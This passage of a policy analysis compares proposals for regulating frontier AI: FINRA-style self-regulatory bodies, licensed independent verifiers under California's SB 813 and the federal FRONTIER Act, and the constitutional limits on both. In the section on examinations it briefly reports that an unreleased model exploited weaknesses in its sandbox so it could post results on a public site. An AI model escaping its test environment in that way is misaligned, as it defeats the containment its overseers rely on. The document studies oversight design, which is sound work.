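| Who must join | Any company with a model trained on 10^26 or more operations | Any company that has developed a frontier model, with 10^26 operations as a first criterion | Nobody at first; later, any lab whose model passes thresholds on set benchmarks | Unknown |
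| Supervisor | An agency in the Commerce Department, built from CAISI | Commerce, Treasury or Energy, among others | The federal government, no agency named | SEC |
| Who pays | Compute providers, through a levy | Industry | Mostly industry | Unknown |
| What the body examines | Safety tests and audits over a model's whole life, including models for internal use | First, whether each developer follows its own safety framework; later, compliance with common standards | Cyber, biological and other high-risk capabilities, and signs of deception | Unknown |
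| When review becomes compulsory | When Congress passes a statute | Possibly once common standards exist | Once the tests have proved "effective and robust" | Unknown |

Under Hassabis's plan, a lab would at first volunteer its model for review up to 30 days before release. The labs would help write the early tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. He expects the tests to be revised perhaps every quarter. Models below the thresholds would be exempt. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs.

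*A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) describes labs submitting models at least 30 days before release, but Hassabis wrote "up to" 30 days, which a lab could satisfy by submitting its model the day before launch.

Hassabis is vaguer still about the move to compulsory review. Once the tests were shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, but he doesn't say when this would happen or who would decide that the tests are ready. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now leads research at the safety nonprofit LawZero, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary review and called for a precise roadmap to a mandatory system, Kahn reported. Britain's experience with press regulation supports his call for a roadmap, because Section 40 also depended on a later decision by politicians, which no minister ever made.

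Google is unclear about whether the audits would be compulsory. A company becomes a FARO member by developing a frontier model, which sounds automatic, but *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), by Google's president of global affairs, describes the audits as voluntary. The early audits would also be mild. Each developer would publish its own safety framework, and an outside auditor would check once a year whether the developer had followed it. The developer could respond to problems before the auditor finished the report, which would stay confidential. A company that had just weakened its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026, could still pass.

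The public knows least about Bessent's plan. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that Wall Street firms and AI developers would both help set the standards. Banks wanted protection from AI-driven cyberattacks, and developers wanted an end to improvised restrictions like the export controls that had made Anthropic disable two models in June. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that by late August officials had circulated a draft executive order for an AI self-regulatory organisation, but it had stalled.

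In September Bessent told a House committee that holding developers liable for what they build was the best guarantee of safety, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. Thomas had argued in April that liability does little to prevent a catastrophe, because a developer knows it could never pay the damages. Both can be right, since most harms are small enough for a court to set damages.

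The chief executives whose companies would be subject to such a body mostly supported it. Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed Hassabis's idea, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI called it thoughtful. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that, like the Federal Aviation Administration, could block a model's release from the first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Industry support makes a law easier to pass but is weak evidence that the law would work. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Anthropic had just spent two and a half weeks negotiating the release of its frozen models with no established procedure. After that experience, almost any predictable regulator would look attractive.

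### Who would be in, and who would supervise

Thomas's second article, from 30 July, has enough detail to test. Membership would extend to any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 operations, the individual calculations that a computer performs. By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations (C) depends on the number of adjustable values in the model, called parameters (N), and the number of words or word-pieces in the training text, called tokens (D):

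C ≈ 6 × N × D

A model with a trillion parameters would exceed the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Thomas writes that only a few models on the market were above it in July.

The count measures the scale of training and is a weak indicator of what a model can do, so a small model with dangerous skills would not be covered. But a developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas Hassabis's benchmarks have to be run on a model to determine whether it is covered. Thomas and Google would both switch to a capability test later.

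Thomas would have the supervisor set the threshold, because it determines who bears the costs and who votes on the rules, and incumbents would set it to favor themselves. The supervisor could also designate a company that had clearly structured itself to stay below the threshold. Hassabis would let the self-regulatory body set the thresholds, which is riskier for the same reason.

Foreign developers would have to meet the rules but would get no vote. Cloud companies and resellers could not offer a closed foreign model until the body had certified the version for American use. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, the company deploying them would be responsible. It could use only registered models that the supervisor had cleared, and it would have to attest that it had not weakened their safeguards. Thomas accepts that a determined individual would get round this. Kahn adds that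 no market rule can stop a foreign government from building a dangerous model for its own military.

Thomas would create the supervisor by splitting CAISI. Its model testers and interagency staff would become a regulator inside the Commerce Department, and its standards work would stay where it is. He passes over the SEC, despite its long experience with SROs, because it lacks the technical expertise and the clearance arrangements to judge cyber or biological threats. In April he had preferred a new agency that would leave CAISI's role unchanged, but by July he thought creating one could take years.

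CAISI was a shaky foundation by then. Its director resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had already replaced its first choice for the post because he once worked for Anthropic, Kahn reported. If officials reject candidates for having worked at a frontier developer, they will have trouble building a supervisor that understands these companies.

### A board that needs two majorities

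Staff would draft the rules and run the tests, and the board would approve the rules and settle disputes. Member companies would elect the industry governors, but independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. In April Thomas had proposed a seat for every member firm, but he came to think this would make the board too large and let single firms push rules that favoured them.

Suppose the board has five industry governors and seven independent ones, and one independent seat becomes vacant. A mostly independent nominating committee proposes a candidate, who needs votes from at least three of the five industry governors and at least four of the six remaining independents. The supervisor can veto the choice but does not have to confirm it.

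Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, and the double vote should produce them. But it would also let three industry governors keep out any critic they disliked. If they blocked replacements for two departing independents, the board would have five independent governors and five from industry. Thomas offers no rule for a deadlock, but could easily add one that lets a departing governor stay until a successor wins both votes.

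He cites the public majority on FINRA's board as a precedent, but FINRA has since asked to reverse it, so an AI statute would itself have to set the balance between public and industry members.

Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Thomas considers this very important because the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Congress can no longer insulate a supervising agency from the White House, so he relies on the private board for independence.

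### Rules, examinations and money

Thomas expects that a private body, left alone, would write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop. His supervisor could therefore request a rule on a given subject by a statutory deadline and impose its own if the body's response was inadequate. This combines the power of the grid regulator's supervisor to order a standard with the SEC's power to rewrite one. To keep a political supervisor from taking over the drafting, the statute would limit the supervisor's edits to listed subjects, require public comment and written reasons, and let the body go to court. Australia's eSafety Commissioner has similar powers, but her replacement standards were slow to arrive. Thomas's deadline would not speed up the supervisor, because it applies only to the industry.

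Examiners would audit how a developer chose its data, trained its model and monitored it after release. Models for internal use would also have to pass safety tests, whereas Hassabis's review begins only shortly before release. Kahn reported that OpenAI disclosed in July that an unreleased model had spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, so that it could post results on a public code site. A review in the last weeks before launch could have come too late to prevent that.

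Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. In April he proposed funding the body through fees on developers. In July he proposed charging the companies that supply computing power instead, which would pass the charge on to their customers. This would give any single developer less control over the budget and would cover foreign and open-weight models that run on American machines. The statute would set upper and lower limits, and the supervisor would approve the budget. However, Google and Microsoft both rent out computing power and build models, so the largest developers would still contribute to the funding.

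Each developer would also name safety officers, who would sit together on a committee that reports directly to the board. The body could require a licence for anyone who signs off a safety evaluation. An officer who signed carelessly could lose the licence, while one who lost a job for refusing to sign would keep it, and other developers would recognise it. Actuaries and lawyers already have credentials that don't depend on their employer. But they have thousands of possible employers, while an AI safety officer might have a dozen, so the licence might protect the officer less.

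### Starting without Congress

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but that what they will do about AI is still unclear. Thomas proposes a voluntary first stage that would not have to wait for Congress. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Under it, the president could sponsor an agreement among AI developers to form a provisional body, with protection from antitrust liability. The body would write testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI. Federal agencies could then buy only from developers that followed the guidelines CAISI had approved.

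The plan offers some market access (M in the joining condition set out earlier), since the federal government is a very large customer. Early members would also shape rules that may later bind everyone. But the plan includes no protection from lawsuits over harm (L), and Bessent opposes giving developers any. A developer that sells little to the government would have few reasons to join.

### Private power and public control

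Under the private nondelegation doctrine, American courts bar Congress from giving a private party unsupervised coercive power over an industry. Private bodies may help to regulate as long as they remain subordinate to public officials, who make the final decision.

*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* concerned when the government must review a self-regulatory body's decision. FINRA had moved to expel Alpine, a brokerage firm, through its fast-track procedure. Alpine could have appealed to the SEC, but the expulsion would have taken effect first, and a broker that cannot trade may not survive long enough to win its appeal. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that this was probably unconstitutional and barred FINRA from expelling the firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits. Because the court was ruling on a preliminary injunction, it judged only who was likely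 to win. It did not find FINRA as a whole unconstitutional. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

An AI body that could pull a model from the market on its own authority would invite the same challenge, particularly from a developer with one main product. Thomas's July design reduces the risk by leaving major suspensions and large fines mostly to the supervisor. A developer whose model failed the tests before release would still be unable to release it until somebody heard its appeal. The Cato Institute suggests setting fixed deadlines for agency review and deciding in advance whether a model may operate under interim safeguards during an appeal.

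The horseracing cases deal with rule-making and enforcement. In 2020 Congress gave a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, power to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety under the Federal Trade Commission's supervision. A federal appeals court in New Orleans struck down the law in 2022 because the Commission had to approve any rule consistent with the statute and could not change the rules itself. Within weeks, Congress amended the law to let the Commission rewrite them.

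In 2024 the same New Orleans court accepted the rule-making but rejected the enforcement provisions because it thought they left too much control over investigations and penalties in private hands. Appeals courts in Cincinnati and St. Louis had rejected similar challenges. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the New Orleans and St. Louis rulings and told both courts to reconsider them in light of a newer decision on delegation. That left the enforcement question unsettled nationally, and in August 2026 the Cato Institute still cited the litigation as a warning for an AI body.

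Thomas designed his proposal to satisfy these rulings. The supervising agency would approve every new rule, and could write its own rules and enforce directly against members. But the fast track he proposed in April would put new test benchmarks into effect before the agency had reviewed them. That is in tension with what he wrote in July, that the doctrine forbids rules from taking effect without government approval. Whether a company may release its model can depend on a new benchmark, so a court might well refuse to treat the benchmark as minor. A nondelegation challenge would most threaten the fast track, which is the main reason to expect a private body to keep up with AI.

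### Who appoints the governors

The Appointments Clause of the Constitution requires principal federal officers to be appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Congress may let the president alone, the courts or the heads of departments appoint lesser officers. Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA violates this clause because it examines firms, writes regulations and enforces federal law without any officer appointed in one of these ways. He is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market group that made the argument in a brief of 22 July 2026 in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

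Morgan reported no ruling in the case in August, and the *Alpine* court had left the question open. *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (Corso, 2026) reported on 19 October that the Supreme Court had been asked to hear a challenge to the fines FINRA imposes through its own disciplinary procedure. A ruling for the broker could call into question any AI body built on the same model.

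FINRA's defenders can answer that its governors are not federal officers, because the industry formed FINRA and the government does not choose its board. The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010). It treated the members of the PCAOB, which oversees company auditors, as officers. It contrasted that board, which Congress created and the SEC appoints, with private self-regulatory bodies.

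An AI body could fall on either side of that line. Thomas suggests that the statute might name the first independent governors. Congress cannot appoint federal officers, so if a court decided that the governors were officers, their appointments would be invalid. A department head could appoint them instead, but department heads answer to the president, so the board would lose the independence from the White House that Thomas intended. His April plan looks safer on this point because the supervisor would have recognised an existing association, the Frontier Model Forum, much as the SEC registered FINRA's predecessor.

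### What changes when nobody has to join

Most of these objections are weaker if membership is voluntary. The Cato Institute distinguishes a body that publishes guidance or runs non-binding tests from one that compels evidence, imposes fines or blocks a release. If a developer can leave a private body and still sell its models, the body has not used public power against it. The *Alpine* argument is then much weaker, because an expelled developer loses only a credential and perhaps some customers. The appointments objection is also weaker, because governors who hold no federal power would be hard to class as federal officers.

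Hassabis's first stage and Google's early audits therefore carry fairly little legal risk. The same is true of Thomas's provisional body, as long as CAISI approves the guidelines and a public official makes each purchasing decision. But if officials threatened export controls against any developer that stayed out, a court might doubt that membership was still voluntary.

Voluntary membership also gives up the main benefit Thomas claims for an SRO, that no developer is at a disadvantage against a less careful rival. If the body gains the power to solve that problem, the constitutional objections return. A government that starts with a voluntary body should therefore write the appeals, deadlines and public approvals into the body's rules from the beginning, because members will resist adding them once they are used to working without them.

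### One body or several

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues from FINRA's history that a private regulator with real power needs close public supervision, and that each new layer of supervision brings the approvals and delays self-regulation was meant to avoid. It says that putting test design, investigation, judgment and punishment in one organisation would make this worse, because such a powerful body would attract constant demands for federal control.

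Its alternative is a set of small specialised bodies. One for cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would define which models count as frontier models and set a minimum standard for all the bodies. Private evaluators would do the research, testing and auditing, and could compete with one another. Either a federal agency would decide whether to punish a developer or suspend a model, or such decisions would take effect only after prompt independent review.

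The last part of the plan is its best, and Congress could adopt it for a single body too. The case for splitting the body is less convincing. A frontier model is one product with many capabilities, so one release might need clearance from several evaluators under several agencies. Thomas had already rejected multi-agency committees as cumbersome supervisors. The Cato Institute concedes that developers might try to fall under the most lenient body, and relies on the common minimum to limit this. Australia's experience is discouraging. X escaped the Commissioner's stricter standard in court because the law had sorted online services into separate sections.

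### Who pays for the definition of "safe"

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy worry more about funding in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. Two of them are a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and a former chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They compare a body funded by AI developers with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. A majority of public governors does not reassure them, because the governors' conflicts of interest can change over time.

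FINRA's record gives the worry some support. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, found that FINRA had not applied its new "restricted" label for high-risk brokers to any firm in the label's first year. SLCG counted at least 13 firms that deserved it, Kahn reported.

Nguyen and colleagues would separate the functions that the other plans combine. Funders outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools. Institutions with a public-interest record, such as the research organisation RAND, would carry out the evaluations. Thomas's levy would not satisfy them because it spreads the cost across the AI economy and brings in no outside money.

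They do not say who would supply the neutral money. Congress could, but Thomas distrusts yearly appropriations, and Impress's dependence on one wealthy donor shows that critics can use private gifts against a regulator. Writing definitions costs far less than testing frontier models, so a modest public grant might be enough to keep industry money out of the work where it would do the most damage.

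A separate weakness is that developers now let outsiders test their models only at their own discretion, under confidentiality agreements and one release at a time. Nguyen and colleagues want contracts that tie several years of funding to several years of access, including access to systems used only internally, so that developers cannot quietly withdraw either.

The body would also hold secrets of a kind that FINRA never has. Some test results would be useful to an attacker, and early access to every frontier model would make the body one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Nguyen and colleagues propose fixing three levels of disclosure from the start: public ratings, findings confidential to the developer and classified details. Google notes that staff could hold security clearances. These measures would control who may read the findings, but a private organisation might still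 be unable to protect its computers from a foreign intelligence service.

Their objection about measurement is harder to answer. Models become too capable for the tests, nobody reports the uncertainty in the results, and a model can change after it passes. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a developer's processes and its continuous monitoring, and label early evaluations as provisional. Google's procedural audits fit this advice fairly well, but Hassabis's eventual pass-or-fail test does not. A developer that failed the test could challenge the result in court and call the regulator's own experts to explain how uncertain it was.

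The critics disagree about how much the body should cover. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that the public will trust a regulator that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality, and want seats for public-interest groups and allied governments. Tech Policy Press' *Google’s AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* similarly objects that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. But the Cato Institute warns that a broader mandate brings stronger pressure for federal control. A narrow remit seems the better start for a new body with unproven tests, as long as other regulators deal with the harms it leaves out.

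### Why not an ordinary agency?

Thomas concedes that Congress could give a government agency everything he wants from an SRO: fees from industry, pay above the civil service scale, faster procedures and industry experts on its committees. But he argues that Congress has never done so and has repeatedly created SROs with these features. He somewhat overstates the contrast, because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded by fees from those banks and sets its own pay. But it does not pay engineers $1 million a year, and it follows ordinary rule-making procedures.

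The choice between Amodei's agency and Hassabis's standards body therefore depends heavily on whether testing frontier models requires staff who command salaries that high. If it does, a private body has a real advantage. If good evaluators would work for less, as recruitment at the British and American AI safety institutes suggests some will, an agency could do much of the same work without the nondelegation and appointments problems.

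## Licensed verification bodies in California and in Congress

Government can license several private verifiers and let AI developers choose among them, whereas the FINRA-style plans rely on a single private body for the whole industry. Lawmakers call such a verifier an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that government licenses or designates to assess AI developers or their models. California enacted a voluntary version of this system in September 2026, and a bill in Congress would require the largest developers to hire an IVO. In both, the developer chooses and pays the verifier, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient with their clients.

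### Regulatory markets

Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this kind of competition in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each regulated company would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which one and switch. Hadfield and Clark expected the regulators to compete on cost and efficiency and to invent new methods of oversight, some using AI.

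Ball names their paper as one of his main inspirations but makes participation voluntary. In his 2025 framework, a government commission licenses private bodies that are technically credible and independent of the industry. A developer that wants a certificate shows one of these bodies that it meets the body's published standards for safety and security. The body audits the developer once a year. In return, the developer gets a safe harbour from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. The body can withdraw this protection if the developer stops complying, and the commission can revoke the licence of a body that ignores such breaches.

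A developer loses the protection if it behaves recklessly or deceitfully. The protection also never covers harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as fraud by an internal system that escapes its test environment. Ball would also accept a weaker version that covers only smaller disasters, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage.

Each body would write its own standards. One might specialise in open-weight models and another in start-ups that build agents on other companies' models. The commission would judge whether an applicant was technically able to do the work but would have no broad power to make rules. The SEC approves FINRA's rules one by one, whereas Ball's commission would approve an organisation and then mostly leave it alone until its next review. A lenient body would therefore be largely free to write an easy standard.

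Ball's main safeguard is that when a body loses its licence, all of its clients lose their legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong. If each client of a lax body has a 2 per cent chance every year of causing a disaster that makes the body lose its licence, a developer that is the only client has a 2 per cent annual risk of losing its protection. With five clients, the risk to each is nearly 10 per cent. Developers therefore have a reason not to all choose the most lenient body.

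This safeguard works well only if losing protection would seriously hurt developers. If a revocation removed protection only for future harm, the other four developers could move to a stricter body within months and would have risked little. A commission might also hesitate to strip several major companies of protection because of one company's failure, though it could send them to other licensed bodies.

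### How SB 813 lost its safe harbour

California's SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. By March 2025 its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, had replaced the text with a plan similar to Ball's. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was then a fellow, sponsored the bill.

The March 2025 version required the state's Attorney General to designate at least one private certifier. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, certification was a complete defence unless the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis for legislators, gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious faults and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the software's developer. The committee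 thought this would encourage companies not to look for dangers, because a company that didn't know about a danger could not have intended the harm.

Both business and consumer groups opposed the plan. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear and that industry had no role in the certifiers. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people who sue companies, pointed out that a developer could already tell a court that it had followed good standards, and saw no reason why a certificate should end the case.

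Fathom told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify as certifiers. It says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no donations from corporations, including frontier laboratories. This answers the worry about industry money, but it is still awkward for an organisation to sponsor the law that creates a licence it hopes to hold.

McNerney weakened the legal protection in stages.

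| Version | Who designates verifiers | What the developer gains in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | A complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| After the April 2025 hearing | Attorney General | A presumption that it took due care, which the injured person can rebut |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | Nothing specific |
| July 2026 committee amendments | A state agency, using a commission's criteria | The audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case |
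| Final act | Government Operations Agency | The same |

The presumption was enough to get the bill through the committee by 10 votes to none, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), but the bill no longer contained it by January. The bill also lost its proposed seven-member commission, which would have written both minimum standards and "advanced" safety standards for AI systems. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes the Chamber of Commerce's objection that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards in fields as different as health care, finance and transport. The criticism is fair, but it applies to any small board, and the commission could have hired staff. The Legislature passed the bill on 30 August 2026, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill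 Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, and it became law on 9 September.

### What the California act offers

The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the requirements for becoming an IVO. Applicants must submit their qualifications and their proposed tests and methods. In setting its criteria, the agency must consider whether an IVO can assess an AI system's risks, has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and stays free of control by the company it assesses.

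An IVO may charge a developer reasonable market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result, so the developer cannot pay a bonus for a good report. The developer can still hire a different IVO the next year.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation, taking account of matters such as misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses. Starting no sooner than a year after its designation, each IVO must send the agency and the Legislature a yearly report on its methods and any changes in its funding that affect its independence. The first reports may not appear until 2029.

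The act sets no fee for designation. Earlier versions let the state recover its costs from applicants and designated bodies, but the final text does not. This makes applying cheaper for a small nonprofit, but the agency will need other funding to check on the IVOs.

Developers don't have to use an IVO, and those that do get very little legal benefit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court would probably have considered such an audit anyway, as the Consumer Attorneys argued in 2025. The clause also doesn't require the auditor to be a designated IVO, so an audit by any competent auditor who followed an identified standard might help the developer just as much.

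Legal protection (L) in the joining condition set out earlier is therefore close to zero, so reputation (R) has to provide most of the incentive to join. The Senate committee thought that a certificate might be attractive enough if customers and government purchasing officers trusted it. That is possible, but neither the state nor anyone else has promised to buy only from certified developers. Britain's Parliament enacted a strong inducement that ministers never put into effect, whereas California's legislators removed theirs from the bill. They had good reason, because it would have given negligent developers immunity in exchange for certificates of unknown quality.

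### The auditor registry in AB 1405

A companion bill by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, AB 1405, would create a public registry of AI auditors. She first proposed that auditors enrol with the Government Operations Agency before carrying out any AI audit that the state requires. In 2026 she planned to amend the bill so that the registry would cover independent auditors who verify the safety of AI systems. The registry would show developers who may carry out these audits, and IVO designation would show who has demonstrated expertise in assessing risk.

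On 1 July 2026, AB 1405 was pending in the Senate Appropriations Committee. At that point, SB 813 could take effect only if AB 1405 also became law. SB 813 as enacted has no such condition, so California can designate IVOs without AB 1405's registry.

A registry also needs auditors to list and audits for them to do. Technology and business groups opposed AB 1405 partly because, they said, the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent". These groups have an interest in delaying audits, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection largely accepted the point and added that California had not yet enacted any requirement for an independent AI audit. Few firms will train auditors until audits are required, and the resulting shortage makes legislators reluctant to require them.

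### The FRONTIER Act's classes of developer

Congress could create that demand. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, with two more members from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees and lists no later action as of 9 September. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

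The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold that Thomas uses. The bill also applies financial tests based on the revenue and spending of a company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

| Class | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
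| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire a yearly compliance auditor, register and pay a fee |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed IVO |

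All of these duties are compulsory, and each class also has the duties of the classes above it in the table. For most of these duties, a developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day.

A company must pass both the spending test and the revenue test to move up a class. A laboratory that spent $15 billion on a powerful model for its own research but had almost no revenue would therefore stay in the lowest class, and would not have to publish a safety framework or satisfy a verifier. The Commerce Department could not close this gap by regulation, because the bill lets it raise the thresholds but not lower them. Congress could easily close it by dropping the revenue test for companies that spend that much.

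The count of operations includes the original training of a model that a company later modifies. A small firm that fine-tunes a very large open-weight model might therefore qualify as a frontier developer, although the bill is not clear about this.

### Two kinds of outside check

The compliance auditor, who needs no licence, checks once a year whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, while the IVO judges whether the framework and the developer's safeguards are good enough. Google's early audits would check only compliance. Under the bill, a large developer's framework must also meet minimum requirements set by the Commerce Department. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish its reasons within 30 days.

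The bill defines a model as "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This standard is surprisingly loose. If a model were expected to produce $20 billion in benefits and had a one-in-ten chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, the expected loss would be $10 billion and the model could pass. Many people would reject that gamble, especially if the benefits went to the developer's customers and the losses to everyone else. Deciding which gambles to accept is a political choice, and the bill leaves much of it to private verifiers.

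The IVO must report at least every six months. It sends its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate over a draft that officials never see. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the fixes are adequate. By day 30 the developer must pass this opinion to the department and publish a redacted copy of the report.

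The IVO cannot fine a developer or stop a release. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, at first for up to 45 days, and the developer can demand a quick hearing (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Because a public official makes the coercive decision, the bill avoids most of the nondelegation problems that a private regulator with its own enforcement powers would raise.

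The bill is less clear about problems that are serious but not imminent. A developer must state what action it "intends to take," but the bill contains no specific penalty for rejecting the IVO's advice. The department would have to specify in its regulations when a fix becomes mandatory.

### How a verifier gets and loses a licence

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. An applicant would submit a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications, the subcontractors it wants to use and its method for keeping up with new models. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate. Expert panels on particular risks would advise on these decisions.

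The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO lost its independence, departed seriously from its plan or fell behind the technology. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke it if models the IVO had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

This defence gives verifiers a good reason to write problems down. It may also lead them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, and officials would then have trouble picking out the serious warnings.

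The federal bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they have assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. California's first version instead gave immunity to developers. Without immunity for IVOs, there might be few applicants, because a small nonprofit could not insure itself against a billion-dollar claim. But immunity removes one of the usual penalties for careless work, leaving loss of the licence as the main one.

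Large parts of the scheme depend on a market that barely exists. The duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the department first licenses one with room for clients, or later for developers that grow into the top class afterwards. If no applicant qualifies, the duty never begins, as happened with India's gaming rules. If only one qualifies, all the largest developers will depend on it.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would review the market for licensed IVOs every year. It would count the IVOs, compare their capacity with demand, look for barriers to new ones and assess how independent they are from the industry. The office could warn Congress that the market was failing, but it could not make anyone enter it.

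The bill would also stop states from imposing their own catastrophic-risk audit and verification duties on developers. Illinois's legislature passed a yearly audit requirement in 2026 for developers with revenue above $500 million, and Trahan's office lists it among the laws the bill targets. California's SB 813 might survive because it imposes no duties on developers.

### Would verifiers compete by being lenient?

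The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned in 2025 that private certifiers competing for business would lower their standards to attract clients. The worry is stronger for frontier AI than for most auditing because there are few clients. If eight developers had to hire an IVO and four IVOs shared them equally, each IVO would have two clients, and losing one would halve its income from this work.

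Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) examined regulatory markets with an evolutionary model, in which companies and private regulators gradually copy the most successful strategies. They found that the way government rewards the regulators matters a great deal. Paying them only when they catch unsafe behaviour tends to fail, because companies learn which regulators are careful and behave safely around them. The careful regulators then catch nobody and earn nothing for their effort, so they stop being careful.

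The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money when government finds that they missed something they should have caught. Some invented figures show what this requires. Say an IVO earns g a year, careful work costs it an extra c, and government discovers a careless IVO's mistakes with probability d. If the careless IVO then loses its income, careful work pays when

d > c / g

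If a verifier earns $5 million and careful work costs it an extra $2 million, government has to catch carelessness more than 40 per cent of the time to deter it. If the verifier earns $20 million, 10 per cent is enough. Paying verifiers well therefore makes supervision easier, as long as they lose the money when they are caught.

The FRONTIER Act resembles the recommended arrangement more than the one that fails. An IVO earns its fee whatever it finds and risks its licence if it misses a danger. But the developer can take its business elsewhere, and the bill has no express limit on switching. If careful work also carries a probability s of losing the client and the income, the condition becomes

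d > s + c / g

A 30 per cent chance of losing the client raises the necessary discovery rate from 10 to 40 per cent for the IVO with $20 million in income, and from 40 to 70 per cent for the one with $5 million. The Under Secretary could order a second assessment at any time to check an IVO's findings, which would help. But a department that lacks experts would still find it difficult to discover 40 per cent of failures, particularly when the failure concerns a catastrophe that has not happened.

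### The record in children's privacy

American law already has a licensed system of this kind for children's privacy online. Under a 1998 statute, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can approve private programmes that check websites and apps. A company that follows an approved programme's guidelines counts as complying with the FTC's children's privacy rule. The FTC has approved seven programmes since 2001 and removed one in 2021, leaving six.

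Aristotle International ran the programme that the FTC removed, which was the first removal in 20 years. FTC staff had warned that Aristotle might not be monitoring its members properly. TRUSTe, another approved programme, kept its approval after settling FTC charges in 2014 that it had skipped more than 1,000 yearly reviews of companies that displayed its privacy seals.

It is hard to say how many companies joined, because the programmes did not have to publish their membership lists. The FTC's 2025 rule amendments require programmes to disclose their members and to report more to the FTC, including on how they discipline companies. The FTC still needed such basic information after more than two decades, which suggests that its supervision had been light.

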